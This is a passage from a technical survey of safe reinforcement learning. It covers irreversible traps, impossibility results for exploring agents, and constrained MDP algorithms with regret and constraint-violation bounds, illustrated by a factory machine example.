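The MDP bounds in the previous section all depend on some way of recovering from errors. According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can make up for any error by doing well enough later. They distinguish three forms of this assumption. The agent may return to a starting state at regular intervals, the MDP may be communicating, so that the agent can get from any state to any other, or the theory may compare the agent with the best policy only from the state it has already reached. Resets limit the damage from a trap, and a communicating MDP has no traps. The third approach leaves the traps in place but doesn't count the reward the agent loses in them.

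### Three forms of the assumption

In a task with resets, such as those UCBVI handles, an agent that can earn at most 1 per step cannot lose more than $H$ in an episode of $H$ steps. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example in which a single error loses the full $H$. At the start of each episode the agent chooses among $N$ actions, only one of which is valid. The valid action leads to a reward of 1 at every step, while any other sends the agent to a "cemetery" state, where it earns nothing until the episode ends. An agent that tries the actions one at a time finds the valid one after at most $N-1$ errors, and no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below $\frac H4\min\{T,N\}$ over $T$ episodes. With ten actions and 20 steps per episode, the best achievable guarantee is therefore between 50 and 180 after ten or more episodes. Without resets, the agent would lose all later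 reward after its first wrong choice.

UCRL2 relies on a finite diameter $D$ instead of resets. Jaksch and colleagues explain that exploring a bad action may take the learner to a bad part of the MDP, and returning can take up to $D$ steps. They write that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds on the regret". In the factory machine example, the bound weakens as errors become harder to undo. With a one-step repair, the bound for UCRL2 is uninformative for about the first 600,000 steps. If a repair took a thousand steps on average, the diameter would be 1,000 and the bound would be uninformative for about 270 billion steps. If nobody could repair the machine, the diameter would be infinite and there would be no bound. For an agent that runs for only a few hundred steps, the thousand-step repair is as bad as a trap.

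The third form places no restriction on the world. Kakade's sample complexity of exploration is an example, because it compares the learner with the best policy from its current state. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and another action leads to a trap, a state with zero reward forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the safe action has a value of 5. An agent that enters the trap on its first step falls short by 5 on that step, which counts as one error if $\varepsilon=1$. From the second step on, every policy has a value of zero, so the agent matches the best policy and the count stays at one. If the agent enters the trap later, the count can also include up to 15 earlier steps, because the value on those steps already reflects the future loss of reward.

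*Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) defends this measure as capturing "the essence of measuring learning". That is a fair description if learning means finding out what to do next, since an agent in such a trap has nothing useful left to learn. But it also means that a theorem can hold in a world full of traps without protecting the agent from any of them. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved that a version of UCRL makes at most about

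$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

errors of this kind, up to logarithmic factors. Their main theorem requires that each action have at most two possible next states, but it does not require that the agent be able to return from any of them. With 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula allows on the order of a billion errors. An agent that falls into a trap on its first step will stay far below that limit.

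Jaksch and colleagues noticed that when regret is measured along the learner's own path, in the extreme case $\gamma=0$ a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards. They instead compare the learner with the optimal policy on the optimal policy's own path, a stricter comparison that requires a finite diameter. Theorists have generally either excluded traps and compared the learner with what was possible from the start, or allowed traps and compared it only with what was still possible.

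### Heaven or Hell

No algorithm can meet the stricter standard in every world with traps, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues shows. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Let the two rewards be 1 and 0. If the agent picks the first action with probability $q$, it loses about $(1-q)T$ on average in one world and $qT$ in the other. At least one of these losses is $T/2$ or more.

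We can make the problem easier by giving the agent a safe action with a reward of 0.5 per step, which it can take any number of times. One other action is untried and leads either to a reward of 1 forever (Heaven) or to a reward of 0 forever (Hell). Suppose the agent takes the safe action for $t$ steps and then tries the other one.

In the world with Heaven, the best policy tries it at once and earns $T$. The agent earns $0.5t+(T-t)$, so it loses $0.5t$. In the world with Hell, the best policy plays safe throughout and earns $0.5T$. The agent earns $0.5t$, so it loses $0.5(T-t)$. The two losses always add up to $0.5T$, so the larger is at least $T/4$. For 10,000 steps, the losses are as follows.

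| Safe steps before trying the action | Loss if it leads to Heaven | Loss if it leads to Hell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 7,500 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 (never tries it) | 5,000 | 0 |

Choosing the moment at random doesn't help, because the expected losses depend only on the average value of $t$. Waiting until halfway gives the best guarantee, even though the agent learns nothing from the 5,000 safe steps. An optimistic algorithm such as UCRL2 would try the action immediately and lose 5,000 in the world with Hell.

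The loss grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per step never falls below 0.25 in the worse of the two worlds. In a bandit problem, a bad result reduces the reward in one round and improves every later choice. Here the agent gets its only evidence when it can no longer use it. If the agent left Hell after ten steps, it could try the action on the first step and lose at most 5 in either world. The impossibility therefore arises entirely because the error is permanent. The problem has three states, and unlimited computing power would not change the result.

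### MDPs that are not communicating

Some theorems cover non-communicating MDPs, but they allow for states that the agent can never reach, not for states that it can enter and never leave. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) points out that designers often include unreachable states by accident. In Breakout, for example, a brick wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but it can't arise during play that starts from a solid wall. In a standard taxi-driving task, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. UCRL assigns the highest possible reward to any state it has not seen, so it keeps trying to reach these states. In the taxi experiment, its regret grew in proportion to the number of steps.

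TUCRL, the algorithm that Fruit and colleagues propose, temporarily gives up on such attempts. If by step $t$ it has tried an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times without reaching any unseen state, it assumes that the action cannot lead to one. The threshold rises with $t$, so the algorithm later drops this assumption. Its regret grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and the diameter in the bound covers only the states the agent can actually reach. The proof assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from all of these, which excludes every trap that could do harm. Fruit and colleagues leave open the case where the agent may become unable to return to its starting state.

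They also proved that uncertainty about which states are reachable can increase regret even without traps. In their example, one action pays 1/2 per step. Another pays nothing, but each attempt has an unknown probability $\varepsilon$ of leading to a state where the agent can earn 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the second action is worthless. Even a million failures don't show that $\varepsilon$ is zero, because if it were one in a million, the chance of a million failures in a row would still be 37%. No algorithm can both find the good state reasonably fast whenever it is reachable (in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$) and keep its regret logarithmic when it is not. TUCRL keeps trying the second action, so when $\varepsilon$ is zero its regret grows as $\sqrt T$ instead of $\log T$.

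This example has a possible Heaven but no Hell. The agent loses only half a point with each failed attempt, so it can safely keep trying forever. If every attempt carried even a small risk of destruction, trying forever would eventually destroy the agent.

### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this concern into a theorem. The standard they examine is weaker than sublinear regret. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it might face,

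$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. The agent may take as long as it likes, and in the end it only has to do as well as possible from wherever it has got to. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent guaranteed to meet it will nevertheless end up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, under two conditions.

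One condition is that the agent must meet the standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. These environments need not have resets or a finite set of states, and their rules may change over time. Cohen and colleagues chose this broad class because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a finite MDP that the agent can fully observe.

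The other condition, called No Heaven, concerns the environment the agent is actually in. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. The agent's value must not approach 1 as time goes on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not settle into receiving almost nothing else.

The first step of the proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose a light comes on infinitely often, and the agent presses a button exactly seven times while the light is on. Now consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the eighth such press, after which every reward is 1. This environment belongs to the class because a computer can calculate its probabilities. Since the agent never makes the eighth press, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. But in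 the second environment, each time the light comes on, the agent could get a value of 1 by pressing the button, while its own value stays below 1 by some margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for any number of presses and for any computable course of action of finite length. The agent must try every such course of action infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

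To finish the proof, suppose that a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The agent will take that course infinitely often, and its chance of surviving $j$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^j$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if such opportunities stop recurring, an outcome Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They also proved a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

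The argument depends heavily on the word "incapacitation". The theorem establishes that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, but not that inaccessibility is bad. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program with no way to destroy itself has lost nothing. They argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of capacity before self-destruction became impossible, and note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means. A fence around a cliff removes one danger without incapacitating anyone, but the definition requires that *no* recurring opportunity remain with even a small fixed chance of destruction.

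The theorem also doesn't specify how long an agent will survive. One that explores more and more rarely could last for a very long time, and a designer who needs it for ten years might not care what happens in the limit.

The main weakness is the breadth of the first condition. The environment in which the eighth press brings eternal reward is bizarre, and the proof fails if the agent may rule out such environments in advance. Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent in a dangerous world, not that the class should be narrowed to preserve it. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he never did, although he might have been missing a great deal by not knowing.

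### What a prior can do

A child who declines to jump is relying on a belief about what would happen. In the Bayesian approach, the agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each world it might be in. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the untried action leads to Heaven. The Bayes-optimal agent tries it at once if $p$ is above 1/2 and never tries it if $p$ is below 1/2. Its expected regret is

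$$0.5\,\min(p,\,1-p)\,T.$$

With $p=0.9$ this is $0.05T$, or 500 over 10,000 steps. With even odds it is $T/4$ for every policy, because the two losses in the table always average 2,500. The prior gives the agent a reason to prefer one choice, but its average regret per step goes to zero only if it was certain from the beginning.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has noted that a prior containing traps is usually unlearnable. No algorithm's expected regret, suitably scaled, goes to zero under such a prior as the discount factor approaches 1 and the agent cares about an ever longer future. There are exceptions, such as when a sign next to the untried action shows whether it is a trap, since the agent can safely read the sign first. But she notes that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for all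 large cases.

Whether a prior contains a trap in this sense also depends on how we divide it into possible worlds. Suppose there is only one world, in which a biased coin decides between Heaven and Hell when the agent acts, with a 90% chance of Heaven. Even the best policy for this world can't depend on the coin's outcome in advance, so an agent that takes the gamble has no expected regret. It still has the same chance of going to Hell as an agent that takes the gamble because it is 90% confident that its world has Heaven.

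We could give up on regret bounds and require only that the agent be Bayes-optimal. Kosoy gives two reasons why this is difficult. The first is that finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if we measure the size of the problem by the number of states and the number of possible worlds, both of which can be enormous. When there are no traps, a shortcut based on Thompson sampling comes close enough to optimal. The agent draws a world at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that world for a while, then updates its beliefs and draws again. This shortcut is disastrous in Heaven or Hell. An agent with a 5% belief in Heaven would try the action in 5% of its draws, and it would learn nothing from the safe steps in between. After 50 draws, there would be a 92% chance that it had tried the action, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would never try it.

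Kosoy's second reason is that Bayes-optimality guarantees good performance only on average over the prior, while the agent acts in one particular world. If its prior assigns enough probability to lifting its left arm leading to Hell, it will never lift that arm and never find out that the belief was false. The opposite error is also possible, since a Bayes-optimal agent with $p=0.51$ will accept a 49% chance of permanent ruin.

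Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which giving up on an action seems sensible. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 1/2 that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that tries the second action on the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for one that never tries it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is 102/103, and trying again has a value of at most 0.456. The agent should then take the safe action from that point on. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will miss half the available reward forever. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, and the argument that an agent must try everything does not apply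 to it.

An agent can therefore avoid traps without trying them if its prior is approximately right about where they are. It can get this information, for example, by asking a mentor or by practicing in an environment where errors do no harm.

### Training in a simulator

An engineer could reply to these results by letting the agent make its errors in a simulator, where a programmer can undo them. A single simulated attempt settles Heaven or Hell. In a larger task, the agent can fall into each trap thousands of times and return to the start each time, so the standard episodic bounds apply. The 8 million episodes of the earlier example would require only computing time. After training, the engineer fixes the policy and deploys it, so the agent never has to explore in the real world. If the simulator matches reality, the guarantee for the final policy carries over, including everything the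 agent has learned about traps. The impossibility results do not apply to this plan, because they concern agents that have to learn in an environment where their errors are permanent.

The weak point is how well the simulator matches the world. Suppose that at each step the probability of any set of next states differs from its simulated value by at most $\eta$. Over $H$ steps, the probability of a catastrophe can then exceed its simulated value by as much as about $H\eta$. With $\eta=0.001$, this is at most 2 percentage points over 20 steps, but over 1,000 steps it is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. If the simulator omits an accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening at each real step, that accident has a 63% chance of happening within 1,000 steps. More training in the same simulator would not reduce this figure.

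Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that assuming a world without traps is riskier than assuming Gaussian noise. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often performs only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but one designed for a world without permanent errors may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because it does not account for those errors.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, grant that one could train an agent entirely in a laboratory where every error is recoverable. But they argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once deployed, and that machine learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. The case for relying on laboratory training is convincing for a robot arm in a closed cell, where engineers can list almost everything that might happen,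 but much less so for a surgical robot or a car on public roads.

Fixing the policy before deployment stops deliberate exploration but doesn't remove the risk. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent will still take an action that nobody has tested there, and it won't learn from the result. If the engineer lets the agent keep learning after deployment, it faces Heaven or Hell again, with whatever knowledge it gained from the simulator.

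The defence also assumes that the effects of training and testing stay inside the simulator. If an agent can act on outside systems during training, resetting the simulator does not undo what it has done to them.

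## Constrained MDPs: safety as a limit on expected cost

When a single reward covers both output and harm, enough output can make up for any amount of harm. A constrained MDP (CMDP) puts harm in a separate account. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit on the cost. For a task with episodes, the problem is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le b,$$

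where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in an episode, $V_c^\pi$ is its expected total cost, and $b$ is the limit. A designer can set several limits at once, for example on collisions and on fuel. Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and CMDPs have since become a common model of safety in reinforcement learning. (A rule that the learner must earn nearly as much as a policy already in use can also take this form.)

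In a simpler version of the factory machine, the operator makes one choice each day. Running the machine hard earns 1 but breaks it on 40% of days. Running it gently earns 0.5 and never breaks it. A night crew repairs any damage, so each day is an episode of one step. The owner allows an expected 0.2 breakdowns a day, and always running the machine hard exceeds this limit by 0.2. The best permitted policy is to choose between hard and gentle by tossing a fair coin each morning. This gives 0.2 expected breakdowns a day and an expected reward of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for always running the machine gently.

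An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that does not randomize, but the best policy in a CMDP may have to, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) explain in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Planning backwards from the last step can also fail, because the right action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in the others. Altman showed that linear programming still works. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step, and the expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities.

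Many of the theorems depend on the Slater gap,

$$\zeta=\max_\pi\,\bigl(b-V_c^\pi\bigr),$$

which is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraint. Gentle running causes no breakdowns, so the gap in the machine example is 0.2. Since costs cannot be negative, the gap is never larger than the limit itself. A stricter limit therefore means a smaller gap, and many of the bounds get worse as the gap shrinks.

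### A price for breaking the limit

The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a price $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of expected cost above the limit:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-b).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary MDP in which each action's reward is its original reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. In the machine example, running hard is worth $1-0.4\lambda$ and running gently is worth 0.5, so the two tie at $\lambda=1.25$. The best policy is to run hard every day when $\lambda$ is below 1.25 and gently every day when it is above. At exactly 1.25, every mixture of the two actions has the same value, so no fixed penalty for breakdowns makes the fair coin the only optimal policy.

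A primal-dual algorithm adjusts the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. Suppose the multiplier is currently 1 and the operator runs the machine hard with probability 0.6. One round then goes as follows.

1. The learner estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its past episodes. For actions it has rarely tried, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward and subtracts one from the estimated cost. (We can assume here that the estimates are already exact.)
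2. It moves the policy towards the actions that look better at the current price. Running hard is worth $1-0.4=0.6$ and running gently is worth 0.5. The learner multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta\times\text{value}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\eta=0.5$, the probability of running hard rises from 0.6 to about 0.61.
3. It changes the price by $\eta$ times the violation. The policy it started the round with has 0.24 expected breakdowns, which is 0.04 above the limit, so the price rises from 1 to 1.02. If the policy had been below the limit, the price would have fallen, though never below zero.

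The designer does not have to decide in advance how much output a breakdown is worth, because the algorithm searches for the penalty that fits the limit. Each round takes little computation, since it only requires evaluating a policy, not solving a constrained problem. The bonuses in step 1 make the learner treat an untried action as though it had a low cost. This helps it find good policies but also leads it to try actions that turn out to be unsafe.

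### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

A simpler version, the dual algorithm, uses the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier each day. In the machine example, with a starting multiplier of 0 and a step size of 0.5, it behaves as follows.

| Day | Price | Choice | Expected breakdowns | Difference from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | hard | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | hard | 0.4 | +0.2 |
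| 13 | 1.2 | hard | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 14 | 1.3 | gentle | 0 | −0.2 |
| 15 | 1.2 | hard | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 16 | 1.3 | gentle | 0 | −0.2 |

From day 13 on, the operator alternates between the two choices forever. Whether this counts as success depends on how we add up the violations. For $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, the weak and strong totals are

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^K\bigl[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\bigr]_+,$$

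where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 alternating days, the weak violation is 0, because each gentle day cancels a hard one. The strong violation is $500\times 0.2=100$. The same thing happens with the reward. Hard days earn 0.25 more than the best permitted policy and gentle days earn 0.25 less, so the weak regret is 0 and the strong regret is 125.

Each episode adds $\eta$ times its violation to the Lagrange multiplier, so the total weak violation is at most the latest multiplier divided by $\eta$, or 2.6 in the example. Keeping the multiplier bounded therefore bounds the weak violation, however far individual episodes are above or below the limit.

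Efroni and colleagues drew attention to this problem when they analyzed four optimistic algorithms for unknown CMDPs. Two of them solve a linear program before every episode, and their strong regret and strong violation both grow as $\sqrt K$. For the other two, which use the Lagrangian, they could prove only weak bounds of the same order. They attributed the difference to the optimization method rather than a loose proof, and left open whether a Lagrangian algorithm could do better. This matters in practice because linear programs take a lot of computation in large problems. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the smaller of their two programs has on the order of 20,000 unknowns and the larger has on the order of 2 million. Many practical algorithms therefore use the Lagrangian.

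The strong measure's protection is easy to overstate. An operator who tosses a fair coin every morning has a strong violation of zero, while one who alternates has a strong violation of 100, but both can expect 200 breakdowns in 1,000 days. They differ in who bears the risk and when. If each day had a different passenger, the coin would expose every passenger to a 20% risk, while alternation would expose half of them to a 40% risk. The strong measure also matters to an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy, because under alternation that policy is the unsafe one half the time.

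### Damping the oscillation

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the open question. Its dual algorithm adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which stops the policy from swinging around the limit, and it achieves strong regret of order $\sqrt K$. However, the learner needs to know a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its margin, and it runs only that policy during an initial pre-training phase. Each later update is also harder to compute than in a standard Lagrangian method.

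*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, by Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), removed both requirements. It contains the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a proof of sublinear strong regret in an unknown CMDP. The algorithm works with a regularized Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\left(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\right),$$

where $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The entropy term discourages sudden jumps from one action to another. The $\lambda^2$ term makes the price shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ in every round before the learner adds the new violation. Together they damp the oscillation, and the policy settles down.

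The policy settles slightly over the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ stops changing when the shrinkage balances the violation, which happens when the violation equals $\tau\lambda$. In the machine example with $\tau=0.01$, the operator ends up running the machine hard on about 53% of days and exceeds the limit by 0.0125 every day. The strong violation over 1,000 days is then about 12.5 instead of 100.

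Removing this error requires $\tau$ to go to zero as the number of episodes grows, but a smaller $\tau$ slows the damping. Setting $\tau=K^{-1/7}$ balances the two effects. Both the strong regret and the strong violation are then of order $K^{0.93}$ (the exact exponent is 13/14), with a constant that depends on the size of the problem and on the Slater gap. For a million episodes, $K^{0.93}$ is about 380,000, while $\sqrt K$ is 1,000. Halving the bound on the average violation takes $2^{14}$, or 16,384, times as many episodes.

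At this rate the theorem offers little practical protection. With a million episodes, the theorem's $\tau$ is about 0.14. In the machine example, the algorithm would then move toward a policy that runs hard on 78% of days and exceeds the limit by 0.11 every day, whereas the alternating operator exceeds it by only 0.10 on average. $\tau$ falls to 0.01 only when $K$ reaches $10^{14}$.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the settings in their theorem are too pessimistic, and they chose the ones for their experiments by hand. They tested the algorithm on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint, which they made conflict with the reward because a constraint that is easy to satisfy causes no oscillation. They tried six configurations of each algorithm and reported the best, averaged over five runs. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating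 the constraint for as long as it ran, while the regularized algorithm's oscillations died down. Changing the learning rate affected how often the standard algorithm oscillated but not by how much. But the standard algorithm did better on the weak measure. The experiments show that cancellation occurs, but one small environment with hand-picked settings is little evidence that regularization would work as well in a large problem.

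The 2024 guarantee does make violations of any fixed size rare in the long run. If the strong violation is at most $K^{0.93}$, then at most $K^{0.93}/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more, which is a vanishing fraction of the total. Müller and colleagues add that no algorithm can be safe in *every* episode without further assumptions, because a learner with no prior knowledge can't identify an unsafe action without trying it.

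### A safe policy at the end of learning

Some applications need a safe policy only after learning ends. Relaxed feasibility means that the final policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted reward and its expected cost is at most $b+\varepsilon$. Strict feasibility has the same reward condition but requires an expected cost of at most $b$.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) established how much harder the strict version is in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. Their learner has a generative model, a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs

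$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{samples for relaxed and}\quad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{for strict feasibility.}$$

The bound for the relaxed version is the same as for an unconstrained MDP. They also proved a matching lower bound for the strict version, so the extra samples are unavoidable in the worst case. The learner collects all its samples first and then runs the primal-dual rounds inside its estimated model. The oscillation therefore occurs only during computation, and averaging the policies removes it.

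A learner without a simulator has to reach each state by acting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives the corresponding bounds for this case. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and strict feasibility takes $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, again ignoring logarithms. With $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the strict bound is 10,000 times the relaxed one. For 100 states, 10 actions and $\varepsilon=1$, the bounds are about 10 billion and 1 million episodes, respectively.

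The factor arises because the learner has to leave a margin for estimation errors. To be sure that the final policy respects the limit, the learner aims for a slightly stricter one, $b-\Delta$, which reduces the reward. Suppose we replace the best permitted policy with the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. The expected cost is then at most $b-\Delta$, and the expected reward falls by at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep this loss to at most $\varepsilon/2$, the learner can tighten the limit by at most $\Delta=\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, or 0.005 in the example. It therefore has to estimate costs to within about 0.005 instead of 1. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of this error, which gives the factor $H^2/\zeta^2$ up to a constant.

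The relaxed guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is well below $b$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the final policy may exceed the limit by ten times the margin of the safest policy. Both guarantees also apply to a mixture of policies. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues returns a mixture of all the policies it used during learning, and strict feasibility means that the mixture's expected cost is within the limit, so a policy drawn from it may still be unsafe. During learning, the algorithm bounds only the weak violation, so safe episodes can still cancel unsafe ones.

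### No violations while learning

Learners can satisfy the constraint in every episode if they start with a policy they know is strictly safe. Tao Liu and co-authors used this assumption in 2021 to obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes with no violations, and Stradi and co-authors extended the approach in 2025 with the S-OPS algorithm. Zuo and Stradi (2026) describe and improve S-OPS in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. In their setting, the transition probabilities and average costs stay fixed, but an adversary may change the rewards in every episode.

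S-OPS searches optimistically and acts pessimistically. Before each episode it picks a candidate policy that would be good if the costs were as low as the data allow. It then calculates an upper bound $w$ on the candidate's expected cost, as if the costs were as high as the data allow. If $w$ is above the limit, the learner draws lots between the candidate and the known policy, the baseline. With $\beta$ as the baseline's expected cost, it uses the baseline with probability

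$$p=\frac{w-b}{w-\beta}.$$

The expected cost of the lottery is then at most $p\beta+(1-p)w=b$. The candidate's probability, $1-p$, equals $d/(w-\beta)$, where $d=b-\beta$ is the baseline's margin.

Suppose the machine operator knows that gentle running never causes a breakdown but knows nothing about hard running. At first $w=1$, so the operator can run hard on 20% of days. Even if every hard day ended in a breakdown, the expected number of breakdowns would be 0.2 per day. As evidence accumulates, $w$ falls towards 0.4, and the probability of a hard day rises towards 50%, the best permitted policy, without the operator ever exceeding the limit.

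Progress is much slower with a poor baseline. If the only policy known to be safe had 0.19 expected breakdowns, the margin would be 0.01 and the operator could try hard running on only 1.2% of days. A much safer policy may exist that the operator does not know about. Zuo and Stradi therefore propose MA-OPS, which looks for a better baseline before trying to earn much reward. It makes a pessimistic estimate of its current candidate's margin and an optimistic estimate of the largest margin any policy could have. When the first is at least half the second, it stops searching and runs S-OPS with the new baseline. Throughout the search, it uses the same lottery to stay within the limit.

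The gains are largest when the known margin $d$ is much smaller than the Slater gap $\zeta$. For a million episodes with $d=0.01$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the bounds are as follows, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the MDP.

| Algorithm and analysis | Regret bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original analysis | $\sqrt T/d^2$ | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | $\sqrt T/d$ | 100,000 |
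| MA-OPS | $\sqrt T/\zeta+1/(d\zeta)$ | 11,000 |

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on the MA-OPS rate by more than logarithmic factors. The term $1/(d\zeta)$ comes from starting with a weak baseline. In their proof, one of two attractive actions has a large margin and the other breaks the limit, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A policy that is safe in both cases can give these actions a total probability of only about $d/\zeta$. Each trial provides evidence of order $\zeta^2$, so an episode provides evidence of order $d\zeta$, and the learner needs about $1/(d\zeta)$ episodes to tell the actions apart.

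*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), extends zero violation to tasks with several competing rewards, such as speed and energy use. One version explores without knowing how the rewards will be weighted and can later compute a safe policy for any weighting without further exploration. In theory, weaker prior knowledge does only modest harm. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and still avoid all violations. If it knows no safe policy, its total violation stays below a bound that does not grow with the number of episodes. The algorithm also returns a single policy that is within the limits, which avoids the final lottery in the work of Liu and colleagues.

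However, "zero violation" holds only with high probability, and the limit applies to the expected cost. In S-OPS and MA-OPS, it applies to the expected cost before the learner makes its random choice. On a day when that choice is hard running, the operator faces a 40% chance of a breakdown. Over 1,000 days, the machine may break about 200 times without this counting as a violation.

### Limits on single steps

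An episode-level limit also lets low-cost steps offset a high-cost one. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the limit on total expected cost is 1. A policy that takes an action of cost 0.9 at one step and zero-cost actions at the other nine is within the limit. If the cost is the probability of injuring someone, this policy satisfies the constraint despite a 90% chance of injury at that one step.

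Step-wise constraints limit the cost of each decision. Zuo and colleagues (2026) call an action safe if its average cost is at most a threshold and every state it could lead to also offers a safe action. They calculate the safe actions backwards from the last step. Under this definition, even a zero-cost action is unsafe if it could lead to a state with no safe actions. An episode-level limit protects against such traps only to the extent that they raise the expected total cost.

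Li and colleagues also use the word "stepwise", but for a weaker requirement, which limits the expected cost at each step, averaged over all the states the agent might be in. With a threshold of 0.1, a policy could have a 10% chance of reaching a state where it takes an action of cost 0.9, if it incurs no cost in other states, because the average cost is 0.09. The definition of Zuo and colleagues forbids that action however rarely the agent reaches the state.

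The stronger definition does not come with zero violation during learning. The learner of Zuo and colleagues does not need to know any safe policy in advance. It starts by treating every action as possibly safe and removes an action when the data show that its cost is too high or that it leads to a state with no safe choices. Its total violation, with no cancellation between steps, is of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2.$$

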